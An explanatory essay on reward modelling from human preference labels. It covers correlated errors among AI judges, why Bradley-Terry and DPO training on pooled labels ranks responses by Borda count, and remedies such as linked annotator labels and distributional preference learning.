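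However, a bias that people and models share would not show up in the table. A preference for longer answers is a likely example. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, both people and AI judges slightly favoured longer answers, people a little more so. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found the same bias in several AI judges, and the weakest model was affected most. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that no test that uses human labels as its reference can catch errors that models share with people. Such a test is also easier to pass when the human annotators are weak, so *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends that researchers report how well the annotators agreed with each other.

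Comparing models with an average of several people's scores also makes the models look better than they are, as comparing them with a majority does. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) suggests that this is why its AI judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual ability, the average score from three models correlated at 0.78 with the average from three people, compared with about 0.71 between two individuals. But the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.91 between the two averages if models and people were judging exactly the same thing, so they were probably judging something similar but not identical.

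Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested directly whether models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labeled. An error meant departing from the human majority. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2. On preference pairs from RewardBench, they were worth 2.0, and the best single model was right more often than the majority of nine (95.5% against 92.7%). Ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on three sets of sentence judgments.

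When all nine models agreed on a sentence item, they still contradicted the human majority 9.1% of the time. Some of those answers are probably defensible, because the majority was sometimes slim. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Using models from different developers helped little, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors contained models from two different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem either.

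*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a similar pattern for ratings. On all seven datasets with graded scales, AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When one judge, a classifier called Jev, made its most confident errors, the others repeated its answer 96% of the time, against about 50% if errors were independent. But noisy human labels would produce this pattern too, since every accurate judge makes the same "error" when the label is wrong. On four of the six datasets with several raters, the judges' weighted kappa with the human labels was higher than the raters' weighted kappa with one another. On learners' essays, the judges' kappa was much lower than the raters' (0.18 against 0.50), so the judges clearly applied a different standard there.

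AI annotators don't always agree either. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models that checked medical answers had an average kappa of only 0.118, partly because one of them accepted nearly everything. Agreement above 90% is good evidence that models apply a similar standard consistently, but the developer still has to find out whose standard it is. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that on contested questions, such as what counts as hate speech, such agreement may hide human disagreement worth keeping.

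### What pooled labels recover

Human labels can hide that disagreement too, once a developer pools them to train one model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what the model then learns. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is.

Their theorem applies when a Bradley-Terry model can give each response any score and is trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses. Under these conditions, the model's scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. The term comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for every rival a voter ranks below them.

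Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Low-income students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid program, while the high-income majority would rather read something else. Suppose each student always chooses the response with the higher utility, and the utilities are as follows.

| Response | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average utility | Borda count |
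|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

Mentioning the grant has a higher average utility, but leaving it out has a higher Borda count. The reward model ends up giving leaving it out a higher score, by a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the best language model for that reward multiplies the odds of leaving it out by about a million, so low-income students would almost never hear about the grant.

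The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two responses, but it can favor a compromise when there are more. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that DPO also ranks responses by Borda count, and illustrate the result with three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
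|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins slightly more comparisons than the others, because each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which win rates level off as reward gaps grow. If the starting model writes all three lengths equally often and β is 0.1, the best model for the average reward writes medium summaries 2% of the time. A model trained with DPO on the pooled labels would write them 36% of the time.

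A response's Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the dataset, and more data would not fix this. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, even though nobody's preferences had changed. In half of those cases, shifting less than 23% of the appearances from some answers to others was enough.

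But pooling is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the differences between people act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every response. Ordinary slips and scattered differences in taste can fit this assumption, but it fails when a minority cares strongly about particular responses. Even then, average utility isn't always the better goal, because a small group with extreme preferences could outweigh everyone else. The Borda count limits that group's influence, but it gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by voting against a rival response they like.

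### Why anonymous labels cannot reveal the average

A developer who does want the average reward cannot get it from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for people who always choose the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any preference model, including Bradley-Terry, in which the probability of choosing a response varies smoothly with the reward gap, as long as there are at least two groups and two responses.

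Two populations can choose response A equally often even though their average reward gaps favor different responses. Suppose everyone in the first population has a reward gap of 0.41 in favor of A and so chooses it 60% of the time. In the second, 80% of people have a gap of 1.1 in favor of A and choose it 75% of the time, while the other 20% have a gap of 10 in favor of B and practically always choose B. The second population also chooses A 60% of the time overall, but its average gap is about 1.1 in favor of B. With one anonymous label per person, no amount of data would distinguish the two populations.

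We can tell the populations apart by comparing two labels from the same person. If everyone judges this pair twice, 36% will choose A both times in the first population (0.6²) and 45% in the second (0.8 × 0.75²). The second figure is nine points higher because people in that population differ in how likely they are to choose A.

### Remedies and their costs

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses such linked labels to correct DPO. A second model is trained to predict how often one person makes two given choices together. Its predictions are used to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary, and the corrected loss accounts for that variation. Developers only need to keep an anonymous ID for each annotator and train the extra model. But the correction is approximate, and the researchers tested it only on a small artificial problem.

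An exact correction needs much more data. If every group labels every pair, the odds that all groups choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of each group's odds, so the log-odds are the sum of the groups' reward gaps. A loss that uses only the unanimous pairs therefore recovers the average reward. When the three groups above compare the medium and short summaries, medium wins 50.3% of individual votes but only 27% of unanimous ones, so the unanimous votes correctly favor the short summary. However, the groups would be unanimous on only 9% of these comparisons, and the rest would go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any direct preference loss that reliably finds the best model for the average reward must discard every pair on which the groups disagree.

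They also simulated three groups with different preferences for response length on HH-RLHF prompts. Training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. However, they drew new votes for each pair until all three groups agreed, so the gain doesn't account for the discarded votes.

Training a separate reward model for each group avoids this waste. The developer averages the groups' scores, uses the result to relabel the data, and then runs DPO as usual. This takes more computing and storage, and someone has to decide what the groups are. A group that makes up 5% of annotators would supply only 1,500 of 30,000 labels. The scores also measure how consistently a group chooses, so a group that cares deeply but answers carelessly would look nearly indifferent.

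Knowing who gave each label can also help estimate each annotator's reliability, as in RE-PO. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) multiplies the reward gap by a number between −1 and 1 for each annotator, where 0 means random clicking. An annotator with consistent but opposite taste gets a negative number, so the method treats their votes as evidence for the responses they reject.

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, needs no identities. It gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. One version uses a mean μ and a standard deviation s, like the model that Zhang and colleagues later used to look for split pairs. Its loss when A beats B is

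−log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread s is meant to be large when hidden context matters.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A distributional model that judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range of scores did so for 13.4%, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with the ordinary model's 68.2%. When the distributional model used the average of the range instead, it preferred the harmful response for 32.1% of jailbreaks, so the improvement came from judging responses by their lowest scores.

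The same caution would count against mentioning the Pell Grant, because students disagree so strongly about it. The estimated spread is also less certain than it looks. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator cannot reliably recover from anonymous labels how much people's reward gaps vary, so a distributional model has to rely on assumptions about the distribution's shape.

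### One standard or many

These remedies assume that a developer wants to represent everyone's preferences, but a developer may also legitimately set one standard and train annotators to apply it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which people give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a given rule. In its experiment, three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 posts as hateful or not. Kappa was 0.20 for the group that gave their own views, 0.15 for the group with only a short definition, and 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines, so a standard has to be detailed to have much effect.

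The agreement of 0.78 shows that people could follow the guidelines, not that the guidelines define hate speech correctly. Consistency is valuable in itself for content moderation, because two users who post the same thing should get the same decision. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) therefore recommends prescriptive annotation for most detection datasets. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) agrees about moderation but considers neither approach better in general, as long as the dataset's creators know what they will use it for.

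Shirali and colleagues accept that one policy for everyone may be better where truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A vote should not decide whether a chatbot gives a dangerous drug dose. People can also criticize a written standard in a way they cannot criticize pooled labels. Pooling also imposes a standard, but it depends on which annotators happened to take part and which responses they saw. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) hold the organization that builds the application responsible for explaining whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

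High agreement can make a bad standard look good, so a developer needs to check both that annotators apply the standard and that the standard serves users. For the first check, the developer can measure agreement and test annotators on cases that experts have already decided. For the second, the developer can let a sample of users choose freely between responses and compare their choices with the labels. In the example where annotators picked the response that covered more, they would do very well on the first check, but the second would show that the labels match users' preferences only 59% of the time.

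Developers can also use different approaches for different questions. Fixed rules suit factual errors and dangerous requests, while separate models or user settings are better suited to length, tone and format. Keeping each annotator's labels with an anonymous ID takes almost no extra effort and lets developers use either approach later.
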